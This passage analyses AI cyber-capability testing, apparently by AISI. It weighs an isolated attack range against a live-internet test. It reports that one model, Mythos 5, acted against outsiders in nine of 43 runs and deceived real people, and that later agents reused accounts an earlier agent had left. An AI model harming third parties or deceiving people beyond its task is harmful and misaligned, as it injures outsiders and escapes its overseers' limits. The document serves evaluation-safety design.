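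AISI ran its Zero Energy range with the internet off and its July test with the internet on. Both measured how well models could attack a simulated network, and the July test also compared an existing range with a new one. AISI allowed internet access in July so that agents could download tools. Storing tools inside the sandbox would have met most of that need, so the live connection added little to V.

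It added a good deal to H. Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs and acted against outsiders in nine of them, or 21%. Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, or 3%. If runs were independent, a batch of five with Mythos 5 would have had about a 69% chance of at least one such incident (1 − 0.79^5). They were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, but the risk was clearly high. The isolated range was the better test of hacking skill.

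The live test showed, by accident, that an agent would deceive real people, which the isolated range could not have shown. AISI says it had never seen such behaviour so clearly outside a laboratory scenario. Now that testers know it can happen, repeating the test would teach them less, and they can study much of the rest in simulation. Another live test might be justified if an important decision depended on whether the behaviour carries over to real targets. Testers could then restrict the agent to a few sites whose owners had agreed to take part, with someone watching who could stop it.

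The answer also changes as models improve. A stronger model is more dangerous on an open network, and testers learn less from a range that it always solves. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Testers should therefore decide again for each new model, even if the test hasn't changed.
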